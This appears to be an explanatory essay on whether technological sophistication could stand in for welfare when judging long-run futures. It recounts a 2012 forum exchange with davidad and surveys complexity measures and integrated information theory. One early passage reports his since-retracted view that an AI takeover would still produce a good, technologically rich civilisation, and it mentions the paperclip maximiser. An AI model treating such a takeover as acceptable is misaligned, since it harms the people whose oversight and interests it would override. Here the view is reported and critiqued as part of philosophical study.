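# Technological sophistication as a proxy for good long-run outcomes, compared with happiness and suffering

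## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A civilisation's technological sophistication is one of several standards that writers on the long-run future have proposed for telling a good future from a bad one. The more usual standard is welfare, or how well lives go for those who live them, which in its simplest form means how much happiness and suffering a future contains. The two standards often lead to the same judgement, since medical technology, for example, relieves pain. They lead to different judgements about futures in which very capable people or machines lead miserable lives, and about futures that are happy but technologically stagnant.

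The dispute involves a few terms from the philosophy of value. A thing has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. Many people would say that an evening with an old friend has intrinsic value, because they would want it even if nothing came of it. A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to, as a bus ticket is for the journey. A proxy is a quantity that people track or pursue because they think it goes with something else they value. For example, a parent watches a feverish child's temperature because it usually goes with how ill the child is. Unlike a thing with instrumental value, a proxy need not help bring about what it stands for. Hedonic values count pleasure and happiness as good, and pain and suffering as bad, because of how they feel. In this sense, a toothache is bad because it hurts, even if a dentist finds nothing wrong.

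A person can value technology in several of these ways at once, which causes much of the difficulty in the debate.

### The exchange of April 2012

A short statement of the case for technology comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, was then twenty and a doctoral student in biophysics at Harvard. In *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience*, davidad (2012) shared a lecture and described a plan to "upload" the nematode worm *C. elegans* by building a working computer model of its nervous system. He later worked on AI safety and was a Programme Director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025), a role he has since left.

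A reader called XiXiDu asked how projects like this one affected the chance of a positive or negative Singularity, the hypothesised point when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. davidad replied that the question was hard for him because he valued technological progress "as an intrinsic good". He said he was not "partisan enough to prioritize human values over the Darwinian imperative" and did not worry about AI risk.

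Writers on AI risk often use the example of a superintelligence that has the sole goal of making paperclips and that turns everything within reach into them. Part of davidad's confidence came from his view that nobody could attach a goal to an intelligence in this way. He expected such a machine to postpone making paperclips while it developed mining, fabrication and space travel, or to edit the goal out of itself. On this view, even an AI takeover would lead to a technologically rich civilisation.

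Wei Dai, a cryptographer and regular contributor to the forum, tested how far this went by asking about two scenarios from the economist Robin Hanson. In one, uploaded minds multiply until most live at subsistence. In the other, competing colonists burn through the resources of space. Neither seemed particularly bad to davidad. He doubted that people today had the authority to judge the values of a far more advanced civilisation, and he pointed out that nobody now regrets having lost the values of 50,000 BC.

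That answer could mean that present-day people have no standing to rank future civilisations, or that davidad was ranking them by their technology. To find out which, Wei Dai offered a test case in which a single uploaded mind takes over the world and, for the sake of stability, halts technological progress short of what the universe could support. He asked whether that would be worse than other outcomes and, if so, what made technology "such a great thing, compared to say pleasure, or happiness, or lack of suffering". He also asked whether davidad was really close to indifferent between a universe full of happiness and one full of people or AIs struggling to survive and reproduce, if both had similar technology.

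He confirmed that he was judging by technology and said that the halted future would be worse. He did not separately answer the question about indifference but offered two justifications instead.

One was that "from a standard utilitarian perspective" technological progress is a fairly good long-term indicator of lack of suffering. Utilitarian theories rank outcomes by the welfare in them. His example was Europe compared with Africa. He knew of arguments that happiness had fallen since 1950 while technology had advanced. He compared the later twentieth century to the fall of antiquity, treating it as a "dark age" in which people forgot how to get to the moon, and he expected it to pass.

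davidad's other justification was a challenge to Wei Dai to define pleasure, happiness or lack of suffering. If asked in turn to define technological progress, davidad said, he could point to "sophistication or integrated information as reasonable proxies". Sophistication, as a technical term, is roughly the part of an object's shortest description that captures its structure and leaves out its randomness. Integrated information comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness and measures how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts taken separately. davidad conceded that "progress" and "complexity" were vague notions, but called them "decidedly less vague" than pleasure and suffering.

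His reason was that adding up pleasure requires first dividing the world into separate subjects who feel it, and he considered that division a value judgement. Suppose two identical copies of an uploaded mind run side by side, enjoying the same thing. Whether that counts as one pleasure or two depends on whether the copies count as one subject or two. He claimed that sophistication and integrated information need no such division, whereas a pleasure metric leads to "lots of weird paradoxes".

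He added that a mind that can rewrite itself and aims at pleasure as humans understand it could turn its own pleasure signal up to the maximum and do nothing else, which is known as wireheading. Superintelligences that avoid wireheading must therefore have "a fundamentally different concept of pleasure", and a metric built on the human concept probably would not apply to them.

In earlier comments on the same site, davidad had called himself "a disciple of Kurzweil", the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts smooth exponential progress towards superhuman machines. He had also said he was confident that Tononi "is on to something", but less confident that it should be called consciousness. For him, then, integrated information could be worth using even if it did not measure felt experience.

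Wei Dai answered with counterexamples, including hunter-gatherers who became farmers. He then asked whether davidad valued technology as an end in itself or as a proxy for his real values, which davidad perhaps could not easily define but might be something like "life being good". Most of the later debate depends on this question.

Wei Dai got no direct answer. XiXiDu offered a paraphrase of davidad's view, saying that people can quantify technological progress, while other ways of rating the world either resist quantification or lead to contradictions. Progress leads to complexity, on this view, and complexity leads to new kinds of values, which will be intrinsically valuable even if they are wholly alien to us. So we should increase complexity, and "Never mind the outcome, it will be good." In reply, davidad said he could not have put it better himself. The paraphrase does not settle Wei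 Dai's question, because XiXiDu presents complexity partly as the one thing anybody can rate and partly as the source of other things that have the intrinsic value. Wei Dai then asked whether a precise definition of suffering, and two futures with equal technology and unequal suffering, would change davidad's mind, but davidad did not reply.

Elsewhere in the thread davidad professed "the utmost faith in Nature" to make everything better on average in the end, wars and other dips aside. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, objected that the laws of physics do not care. The word "faith" had been no mistake, davidad answered, and he admitted that his thoughts about complexity and entropy did not logically imply that life will be good. The best argument he could give ran as follows:

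1. Assume the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so that there is a whole population of alternative futures.
2. Assume that the only stable end states are worthless ones, such as the heat death of the universe.
3. Let value be a continuous function of the state of the world, with zero as its lowest possible level.
4. By Conley's theorem, a result about the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems, the value of each future then either tends to zero or grows without limit.
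5. Disregard the futures that tend to zero, because nothing anyone does in them leaves a lasting trace, and act as if only the growing ones exist.

He himself called the third and fifth steps big leaps. The third also affects the comparison with happiness and suffering because it uses a scale that stops at zero, so no future can be worse than an empty one, however much suffering it contains.

### Three claims in one

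At least three claims are at work in the exchange, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

The claim that technology *indicates* welfare is empirical. Relevant historical evidence includes how health, violence, hardship and reported happiness changed when societies took up farming or industry, and whether technology or something that came with it, such as better government, caused those changes. The answer depends on whose welfare counts, since a change that helps people may harm the animals they keep. A link found in the past would also have to hold for technologies unlike any so far. Someone who accepts only this claim still judges futures by welfare, and has no reason to prefer the more advanced of two futures once the suffering in each is known.

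The claim that technological sophistication is *better defined* than welfare needs a different kind of evidence, which is mathematical and conceptual. The first questions are whether any definition of sophistication or integrated information gives a definite answer for something as large as a civilisation, whether anyone can compute or estimate that answer, and whether it depends on arbitrary choices about how to describe the system or where to draw its boundary. A high score would also have to match what people ordinarily mean by advanced technology, or the definition would be measuring something else. The same tests apply to the best available measures of pleasure and pain. Even if sophistication proved clearly better defined, it would remain open whether being easy to define is a reason to care about something. Wei Dai raised this doubt by asking about the "smoothness" of the universe.

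This claim is in tension with the indicator claim. We need a usable notion of suffering to observe that technology goes with less of it, and the argument from vagueness casts doubt on whether we have one.

Historical evidence could not establish that technology is *good in itself*, because technology never changes without other things changing too. Philosophers usually test such claims with imagined cases that hold everything else fixed. They might ask whether, of two futures with the same happiness and the same suffering, the far more technologically advanced one is better. They might also ask whether a civilisation of brilliant machines that feel nothing is better than empty space. If people still prefer the advanced future after careful reflection, that is evidence for the claim. It is weaker evidence if their preference rests on something else they tend to picture along with technology,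 such as knowledge, achievement or beauty.

### davidad's change of mind

Five of the seven comments in which davidad discussed values in that thread are now labelled "no longer endorsed", with no reason given. They include the one about intrinsic good, the one with both justifications, and his approval of XiXiDu's paraphrase. The comment about faith does not have the label, and neither does one in which he doubts whether an AI would have goals separable from its intelligence.

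In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions in davidad's understanding*, a January 2026 dialogue with Vals, davidad returns to his 2012 comments, which he says he "officially retracted" and is now "tempted to unretract". He began to doubt his earlier view when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He realised that dangerous strategic ability might develop without wisdom, or without any orientation beyond one narrow goal, and the paperclip maximiser began to seem more coherent to him than it had in 2012.

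In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he puts the turning point slightly later, at AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero used none and surpassed it, which suggested to him that an AI with nothing human in its training could be better at destructive tasks than one that had learned from people. He also says that his old view began in 1999, when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at the age of eight and took from it that very intelligent machines would be very wise.

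*Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good*, also from January 2026, gives the fullest chronology of davidad's views. From 1999 to 2012 he held that superhuman ability in every cognitive domain implies superhuman morality. Between 2016 and 2023 he thought that a system could have strategic ability without moral ability. He still thinks this is possible, but that the most efficient way to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent. He now believes he was "right the first time". Gabriel Alfour, his partner in the dialogue, disagreed and held that neither humans nor language models have discovered what it means to be good. Davidad acknowledged that his confidence had returned largely through conversations with language models, and that some people should find this suspicious.

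All of these reasons concern whether intelligence brings good values with it. They affect how much we should worry about AI, but they do little to change the comparison between technology and pleasure.

His recollection also shifts the role that sophistication plays. In 2012 he had offered it as a proxy for technological progress. As Vals and davidad tell it in 2026, the old view was that there is a "natural attractor in mind-space" that values sophistication or Φ, the symbol for integrated information, and that superintelligences pursuing this would be better than superintelligences pursuing human values. The proxy has become the thing that advanced minds want. (The phrase about an attractor did occur in 2012, but he applied it then to mental illness, which he thought might supply the strongest argument for worrying about AI.)

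He also does not now propose to rank futures by a single number. In the same dialogue, he calls optimising one-dimensional measures of the world "essentially, the root of all evil", and he expects independent minds to agree on principles that value consciousness, compassion and the relief of suffering. He still draws on the idea of integrated information, though. He describes the good as a kind of flourishing that has to do with exploring diverse futures and integrating the information in them, and he cites Tononi's theory in support.

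## Can a civilisation's sophistication be measured?

If technological progress is less vague than pleasure, as davidad claimed, there should be a way to score a civilisation's technology. Astronomers have proposed scores based on energy. The term "sophistication" comes from separate work by mathematicians, who have tried since the 1970s to quantify the structure in an object.

### Power and energy flow

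The best-known energy score is the Kardashev scale. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet astronomer interested in radio signals from other civilisations, sorted civilisations in 1964 into three types by the power they use. In the version now common, a Type I civilisation commands roughly the power available on its home planet, a Type II civilisation the output of its star, and a Type III civilisation the output of its galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later filled in the steps between the types with a formula, in which P is the civilisation's power use in watts:

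rating = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

A civilisation that uses 10¹⁶ watts gets a rating of 1, or Type I, and each further type uses ten billion times as much power as the one before. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts from all sources. The base-10 logarithm of that number is 13.3, so our rating is (13.3 − 6) / 10, or 0.73. Doubling our power use would add only 0.03, and reaching Type I would take a 500-fold increase.

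Unlike most of the measures below, the rating is definite and fairly easy to estimate. But it measures only how much power a civilisation uses, not what it achieves with that power. If engineers halved the power needed for everything we now do, our rating would fall from 0.73 to 0.70, although most people would call the greater efficiency an advance.

The American astrophysicist Eric Chaisson compares galaxies, stars, living things and societies by their energy rate density, which is the energy that flows through a system each second for each unit of its mass. Some of the results fit the usual idea of complexity. The Sun gives out about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a resting person of 70 kilograms gives out about 100 watts, or 1.4 watts per kilogram. Other results conflict with that idea, such as a kettle ranking above a human brain. A two-kilowatt kettle that weighs two kilograms with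 its water uses 1,000 watts per kilogram, while a brain that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts uses about 14.

In *Universal Ethics*, which proposes an ethics based on complexity, Vidal and Delahaye object that an energy measure leaves out computation. They point out that the number of computations possible per unit of energy has doubled about every year and a half since the 1960s. A modern microprocessor can perform a million times as many operations with the same energy as a computer made forty years earlier, and it has a million times as many transistors. Chaisson's measure captures neither change. It also gives a painting a score of zero, because no energy flows through it. Nor can it measure the intricate patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, because energy plays no part in the simulation. Vidal and Delahaye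 conclude that a good measure of complexity should come from the theory of computation.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Measures of that kind apply to strings of zeros and ones, so the object must first be written as one. There are standard ways to do this for a photograph or a piece of music, but for a civilisation somebody would have to decide what to record, in how much detail, and where the civilisation ends and its surroundings begin.

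The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language will run in another if it comes with a translator, and the translator's length doesn't depend on x.

A short program can print a string of a million zeros, since it needs only an instruction to repeat and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. A short program can also print the first million binary digits of π, using a formula for π and the number of digits wanted. But a string recording a million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so at most one string in 1,024 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

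Kolmogorov complexity is therefore highest for random arrangements. An atom-by-atom description of a city would be longer if the city had been reduced to hot gas than if it were still standing. This makes the measure unsuitable for ranking futures by their technology. davidad instead named a refinement that is supposed to exclude randomness.

### Separating structure from noise

The refinement goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov, the Soviet mathematician after whom the complexity is named. In the early 1970s he suggested describing an object in two parts. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) explains the idea with a biased coin that lands on one side twice as often as on the other. Suppose somebody tosses it a million times and writes 1 for the likelier side and 0 for the other. The first part of the description gives the number of ones, which takes about 20 bits.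 Many strings have that number of ones, so the second part gives this string's position in an ordered list of them, which takes about 918,000 bits. The total is close to the length of the shortest possible description. The first 20 bits describe the pattern in the data, and the rest record chance variation.

Science often divides data in this way. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* gives the example of planetary observations, in which the law of gravity and its parameters are the meaningful part and the rest is measurement error.

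Let a model of x be any finite set S of strings that includes x. K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S and then stops. Picking out x from the |S| members of S takes log₂|S| bits. The two-part description therefore takes K(S) + log₂|S| bits.

Every string has two extreme models. One is the set of all strings of the same length, which is very easy to describe but leaves all the work to the second part. The other is the set {x}, which has x as its only member. It leaves nothing to the second part, but it treats every accident in x as part of the pattern. The definition of algorithmic sophistication avoids both extremes by looking for the simplest model that still gives a nearly optimal description:

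soph(x) = the smallest K(S), over all sets S that contain x and satisfy K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c

The constant c is a small allowance, since the two-part description is rarely quite as short as the best single program.

Moshe Koppel, who named the measure in the 1980s, described it as the least planning that must have gone into a string. He added that if the string arrived as a broadcast from an unknown source, the measure would be the least intelligence we must attribute to that source. This is close to what one would want from a measure of a civilisation.

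The three strings, however, all score low. The best model for the coin tosses is the set of all million-bit strings, which a very short program can list. For the zeros, the set {x} will do, because its K(S) is about equal to K(x), which is tiny. The digits of π look patternless, but a short program produces them exactly, so the same holds for them. Algorithmic sophistication can never be much larger than Kolmogorov complexity, so no string that a short program can generate scores high.

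Some strings do score high, as Alexander Shen proved in the early 1980s in answer to a question from Kolmogorov. But his proof gives no usable example, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces this to a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any fixed system of axioms, there is a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which nobody can use those axioms to prove a lower bound on any particular string's Kolmogorov complexity. Since a string with high algorithmic sophistication must also have high Kolmogorov complexity, the limit applies to both. So even if some civilisation had an enormous score, no one could prove that it was above the limit.

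### Logical depth

Many people feel that π has more to it than a row of zeros, even though short programs can produce both. Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist, captured the difference with logical depth, which is roughly the time a string's shortest program takes to produce it, rather than the program's length. Zeros are shallow because their program only prints them. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the whole string and copies it out. π is deeper because its program, though short, has to calculate the digits before printing them.

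Bennett saw that this first definition was unstable. The shortest program might be only a few bits shorter than a much faster one, and a tiny change in the string could then reverse which was shorter and change the depth enormously. He therefore defined depth as the running time of the fastest program within a set number of bits of the shortest.

| A million bits of | Kolmogorov complexity | Algorithmic sophistication | Logical depth |
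|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Coin tosses | About a million bits | Very low | Very low |
| π | Low | Low | Higher than the other two |

Whether the digits of π count as deep depends on the standard. Bennett gave them as an example of an object with internal evidence of a nontrivial history, and Vidal and Delahaye say that π has a large logical depth. But *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) counts every string that a program can compute efficiently as non-deep, which would include the digits of π, since good methods produce a million of them in seconds. The digits are deeper than the zeros and the coin tosses, but much shallower than some other strings.

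Depth has some appeal as a measure of civilisations. Bennett proved a "slow growth law", under which deep objects cannot arise quickly from shallow ones. He thought a DNA sequence was most plausibly the product of a very long evolutionary process, and one could say the same of a city or a body of science. Aaronson has doubts, because simple programs such as the Game of Life can quickly generate visually rich patterns. Complexity as people usually understand it therefore does not require a long running time.

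Antunes and colleagues proved that depth and algorithmic sophistication, which look like quite different quantities, nearly coincide once depth is put on a suitable scale. The scale uses the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it stops, and which eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate. On that scale, the work needed to compute a million digits of π is negligible. A string with high algorithmic sophistication would need a running time far longer than any physical process could provide. The measure meant to pick out planning and intelligence therefore gives its high scores to things that no civilisation could make.

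### Why a physical world scores low

The problem became clear when Aaronson tried to apply algorithmic sophistication to physics. The physicist Sean Carroll had asked why the complexity of a closed system seems to rise and then fall while its entropy, or disorder, only rises. Cream poured on coffee starts as a separate layer and ends as a uniform mixture. Both states are easy to describe, but the swirls and tendrils that form in between are harder to describe. The universe seems to follow the same course, from a hot and nearly uniform beginning, through galaxies and living things, to thinly spread particles.

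In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, Aaronson first considered algorithmic sophistication as the natural candidate for the quantity that rises and falls, but found that it stays low throughout. If the world is deterministic, with short laws and a simple starting state, then the laws, the starting state and the number t are enough to specify its state after t steps. The laws and the starting state take a fixed number of bits, and t takes about log₂ t. The state's Kolmogorov complexity and algorithmic sophistication are therefore both at most log₂ t plus a constant.

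This ceiling is very low. Measured in Planck times, the smallest unit of time physicists commonly use, the universe is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ steps old, and log₂ of that number is about 200. At the predicted heat death, about 10¹⁰⁰ years from now, the logarithm will be about 500. Everything that any civilisation ever does could therefore raise the ceiling by only about 300 bits. Locating one civilisation within the whole state takes more bits, but that number also grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible locations.

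Algorithmic sophistication is almost always small even if the laws are random. The Kolmogorov complexity of the state can then grow large, because a full description has to record how each chance event turned out. But the laws, the starting state and t still specify the set of states that could have arisen, and the actual state will almost always be a typical member of that set. The set is then a good model of the state, and it takes about log₂ t bits to describe.

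Aaronson proposed counting only programs that run in a short time. The short description of the world's present state is useless in practice, because using it would mean rerunning the history of the universe. He applied the time limit twice. The program that describes the set S has to be fast, or the short description would again put a ceiling on the measure. The programs that try to pick out x using S also have to be fast. A fast program can only approximate the right set, so without this second limit a slow program could exploit the discrepancies to compress x further, and the measure would probably keep rising after the coffee and cream had mixed. He conjectured that the two limits together produce the rise and fall that Carroll described, but he had no proof.

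The limit in his definition, n log n steps for a string of n bits, was only an example, and he said that other limits would serve as well. This freedom matters for ranking civilisations. Semenov and colleagues note that time-limited complexity also depends on the type of computer, and that no type is the right one. A pattern that a faster computer can find within the limit may count as noise for a slower one. davidad had objected that adding up pleasure requires a value judgement, but using a time-limited measure also requires a choice about how much computing a pattern may take to find.

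### The coffee automaton

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, tested the idea on a simulated cup of coffee. They knew of no efficient way to estimate algorithmic sophistication or logical depth, even for versions that limit computing resources, so they used a cruder measure that a computer can calculate.

The simulated cup is a square grid of cells. At the start, each cell in the top half holds a particle of cream and each cell in the bottom half holds a particle of coffee. In one version, the computer picks a neighbouring pair of unlike particles at each step and swaps them. Each cell has room for only one particle, so the particles get in each other's way. In a second version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each moves one cell in a random direction at every step.

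To measure complexity, the researchers blurred the picture by replacing each cell's value with the average over a small square around it, then sorted the averages into three classes: mostly coffee, mostly cream, and mixed. They compressed the blurred picture with gzip, a common file-compression program, and used the size of the compressed file as the measure of complexity. They used the compressed size of the unblurred picture to estimate entropy. Blurring removes random detail, so a thoroughly mixed cup becomes an even grey that compresses to a small file, although the unblurred picture hardly compresses at all.

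Entropy rose in both versions, but complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the width of the grid, while peak entropy and the time taken to reach peak complexity both grew with the number of cells.

Part of the result was an artefact. Where cream shades gradually into coffee, some row of cells lies on the border between two classes, and small random fluctuations move its cells back and forth between them, making the blurred picture look more complicated than it is. The researchers repeated the measurement with seven classes and adjusted any cell that was within one class of the majority in its row. After this change, the peak mostly disappeared when the particles were independent but remained when they interacted.

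The correction agreed with a proof about particles that move independently. The expected amount of cream in each part of the cup then depends only on that part's height and the time, and the actual amount stays close to the expected one, so a few numbers describe the whole blurred picture. Nobody has proved that the interacting version really becomes complex. The size of a compressed file gives only an upper limit on complexity, since a better program might shrink the file further.

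The experiment shows that such a measure can be computed and can behave as people expect, but the measure depends on the choice of blur. Aaronson and colleagues defend theirs by saying that neighbouring particles affect each other, and that people see large features more easily than small ones. This is reasonable for coffee, but less so for a technological civilisation. Much of a civilisation's most advanced work is very small, and a blur that hides individual molecules of cream could also hide the circuits on a chip.

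In comments on a second essay, *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, Aaronson gives an example in which blurring fails completely. If you replace every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10 in a string, however structured, each part of the new string contains equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the blurred version is an even grey. The new string still has all of the original structure, and anyone who knows the code can read it.

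### Defined but not computable

None of the three algorithmic measures can be computed in general. Finding the shortest program for a string would require ruling out every shorter program, and some of those never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will stop.

Aaronson argues in the same essay that this is no reason to call Kolmogorov complexity ill-defined. K(x) has an exact definition, whether or not anyone can compute its value, and mathematicians can prove theorems with it. It also has practical uses. For example, biologists can measure how similar two DNA sequences are by checking how much better they compress together than separately. This partly supports davidad, whose claim was about vagueness, because a quantity can be precise without being computable.

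The analogy with Kolmogorov complexity is less reassuring for someone who wants to compare two futures. A researcher who finds a shorter program at least knows that the true value is no higher than that program's length, but may not know how much lower it is. For the binary digits of π, the gap is huge. An ordinary compression program would find almost no pattern in them and would rate them almost as complex as coin tosses.

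Algorithmic sophistication is even harder to estimate, because it requires searching for both the best model and the best description of x given that model. It is also sensitive to the allowance c, a constant that has no natural value. Antunes and colleagues proved that for some strings, a small increase in c lowers the result by three quarters of the string's length, which would be a drop of 750,000 for a string of a million bits.

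Mathematicians avoid the instability by adding c to the score and choosing the c that minimises the total. This minimum is called coarse sophistication. But *m-sophistication* (2010) proves that no procedure can approximate it by closing in steadily from above or from below, even if very large errors are allowed. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, can be approximated from above.

### Two problems for sophistication

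A more basic objection is that there may be no objective level of sophistication to approximate. In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) argue that it may be impossible to quantify algorithmic sophistication objectively. In the slides for their talk, *The problem of Sophistication*, they say such a measure should capture structure, have no upper limit, and not depend much on which universal machine is used. A universal machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. Kolmogorov complexity meets the last requirement because changing the machine alters it by no more than a constant.

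Changing description lengths by a few bits can greatly change algorithmic sophistication, which is the size of the smallest model whose two-part description comes within c bits of the shortest. A change of machine can make some models a few bits longer and others a few bits shorter. Some models may then stop qualifying while others start to, and the new smallest qualifying model may be far larger or smaller than the old one.

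Bloem and colleagues describe two ways for this to go wrong. In the first, which they call underfitting, too much of the string's structure ends up in the part of the description reserved for noise. For example, the model "the output of some program" has a small, fixed size and fits every string. The second part of the description then contains the program, and with it all the string's structure, so the sophistication is close to zero.

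Most writers on the subject exclude that model by requiring a model to give a result for every possible input. A universal machine can't do this because some programs never stop. Bloem and colleagues describe a model that meets the requirement by running any program but cutting it off after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that the limit affects only extremely slow programs. The model therefore still fits every ordinary string, and on some machines it will always be the one selected. A film's landscapes, faces and dialogue would then add nothing to its score, because only structure that would probably take longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack would count.

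The second problem, overfitting, is the reverse. On some machines, every model except the sets with a single member takes extra bits to describe, and the number of extra bits can be arbitrarily large. If it is larger than c, the set {x} is the only eligible model, and the whole string counts as structure. Algorithmic sophistication is then the same as Kolmogorov complexity, so a million coin tosses score a million bits, though they score almost nothing on a more ordinary machine. They say that underfitting affects every known variant of the measure and overfitting nearly every one. They add that their case for giving up altogether is informal, and that they would be happy to see it refuted.

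*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) argues that the measure is robust, because researchers get essentially the same result whether their models are finite sets, probability distributions or functions, and whether they select a model by finding the shortest description or by another principle. This answers the suspicion that the definition is arbitrary in those respects, but it does not address the choice of machine.

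Other work on the theory partly addresses this problem. Because the score can change so much with c, Antunes and colleagues suggest treating a string's sophistication as a curve that gives a score for each value of c. Semenov and colleagues report that three quite different approaches, based on computing time, two-part descriptions and statistical typicality, produce the same curve, apart from small errors. Changing the machine shifts this curve only slightly, so overfitting becomes much less of a problem. Underfitting remains, because the time-limited model is small on every machine and fits every ordinary string, which leaves nearly all of them with a curve close to zero. Even nontrivial curves may cross, so that one future scores higher at some values of c and lower at others, and anyone ranking the two would have to choose a value of c.

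### What a civilisation can do

Even if somebody solved all these problems and could reliably measure the structure in a complete record of a civilisation, the result might have little to do with how advanced the civilisation's technology is. People ordinarily call technology advanced when it lets a civilisation do difficult things, such as cure diseases or travel between planets.

One reason is that repetition adds almost nothing to the length of a description. Once a program can describe one vaccine factory, it needs only a few more bits to describe a thousand identical ones, yet a thousand factories can protect far more people than one. A measure based on energy would reflect that difference but not an improvement in the factory's design.

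An object's logical depth increases with the computation needed to produce it, whether or not the object is useful. Vidal and Delahaye give the Bitcoin blockchain as an example of great depth. Much of the computing behind it consists of trying one number after another until one meets an arbitrary condition. This helps to keep the currency secure, but doing a thousand times as much of it would not make a civilisation proportionally better at anything else.

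Another difficulty is that technology depends on what people know, whereas the Kolmogorov complexity of a string stays the same however much people learn about it. Suppose astronomers have kept tables of the planets for centuries, and then somebody discovers the law of gravity. Astronomers can now replace most of the tables with a short calculation, and can predict where the planets will be long after the tables end. Yet the Kolmogorov complexity of the old tables has not changed, because a short program for them existed all along. Aaronson makes the same point about Feigenbaum's constant, a number from the mathematics of chaos, whose complexity did not fall when Mitchell Feigenbaum found out how to calculate it.

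A more direct approach would be to list the things a civilisation can do and score it on those. This would be closer to the ordinary meaning of technological sophistication, and people could check many of the items. But whoever drew up the list would have to decide whether a cure for malaria counts for more than a base on Mars, and their answer would depend on what they thought technology was for.

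## Can integrated information serve as the measure?

davidad's other proxy for technological progress was integrated information. The algorithmic measures apply to a description of an object, whereas integrated information depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another. Tononi first published his integrated information theory (IIT) of consciousness in 2004.

Tononi starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as unity. When you look at a white wall, you do not experience its left and right halves separately. According to the current version of the theory, set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), whatever physically underlies an experience must have a matching unity, so that splitting it into independent parts would change how it affects itself. The theory's central quantity, Φ, grew out of attempts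 to measure how much such a split would destroy.

### From units to Φ

Calculating Φ requires treating the system as a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, that change state at regular intervals. It also requires the probability of each possible next state, given each possible present state.

Suppose that two units, A and B, copy each other at every step, and that both are now on. Both are then certain to be on at the next step. If we had set the units at random instead, the chance of that outcome would have been one in four. A formula turns this difference into an amount of information:

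information = p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of the outcome given the system's actual present state, and q is the outcome's average probability over all the states the system could have been in. For the two units, p is 1 and q is 1/4, so the result is 2 intrinsic bits (ibits).

The next step is to cut connections, which means replacing the signals that pass along them with coin tosses. Cutting one of the two connections halves the chance that both units will be on, and destroys 1 ibit. Cutting both reduces the chance to one in four and destroys 2 ibits. The calculation uses the cut that destroys the least information per connection affected. Here each cut destroys 1 ibit per connection, and in a tie the larger total loss is used. The system integrated information, written φₛ with a small phi, is therefore 2 ibits. A full calculation also works backwards from the present state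 to its possible causes and keeps the smaller of the two results, but for these units they are equal.

If A copied B but had no influence on B, a cut in the direction from A to B would destroy nothing, so φₛ would be zero. φₛ is also zero for any feed-forward system, in which signals travel only one way.

A real system such as a brain overlaps with many others, since it contains smaller networks and is part of a larger one that includes the rest of the body. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the theory's rule for choosing between overlapping systems with three units, A, B and C, that influence one another with some randomness. φₛ is 0.06 for A alone, 0.17 for A and B together, and 0.13 for all three. A and B form a "complex", because no set that overlaps with them has a higher φₛ. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, only a complex can be conscious, so A alone and the set of three are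 ruled out, although both have some integrated information.

Φ is then the sum of the integrated information of every distinction and relation within the complex. Some groups of units have causes and effects within the complex that their members cannot account for separately, and the theory calls these "distinctions". A "relation" links distinctions that concern the same units in the same state. Together, distinctions and relations make up the cause-effect structure, which the theory identifies with the experience itself. In the theory, the structure's form determines what the experience is like, and Φ measures how much experience there is.

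In version 3.0, from 2014, one quantity both identified the complex and measured how conscious it was. *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined* (Barrett and Mediano, 2019) describes it as a distance between the probabilities for the whole system and those for its separated parts. Version 3.0 used the "earth mover's distance", which treats probabilities as piles of soil and measures the work needed to turn one arrangement into another. Version 4.0 replaced this distance with the formula above, counted relations explicitly, and used φₛ to identify the complex. davidad wrote in 2012, before either version.

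φₛ and Φ need not agree. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes two systems with the same φₛ, one of which has a lower Φ because it has fewer distinctions and relations. The set of units that wins on φₛ may therefore not be the one with the most Φ.

### Does Φ avoid dividing up the world?

davidad preferred integrated information to pleasure partly because, he claimed, one can evaluate it without first dividing the world into subjects. There is some truth in this. Nobody has to decide in advance whether to measure a brain, half a brain or a household, since IIT itself specifies how to divide the world up, as *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out.

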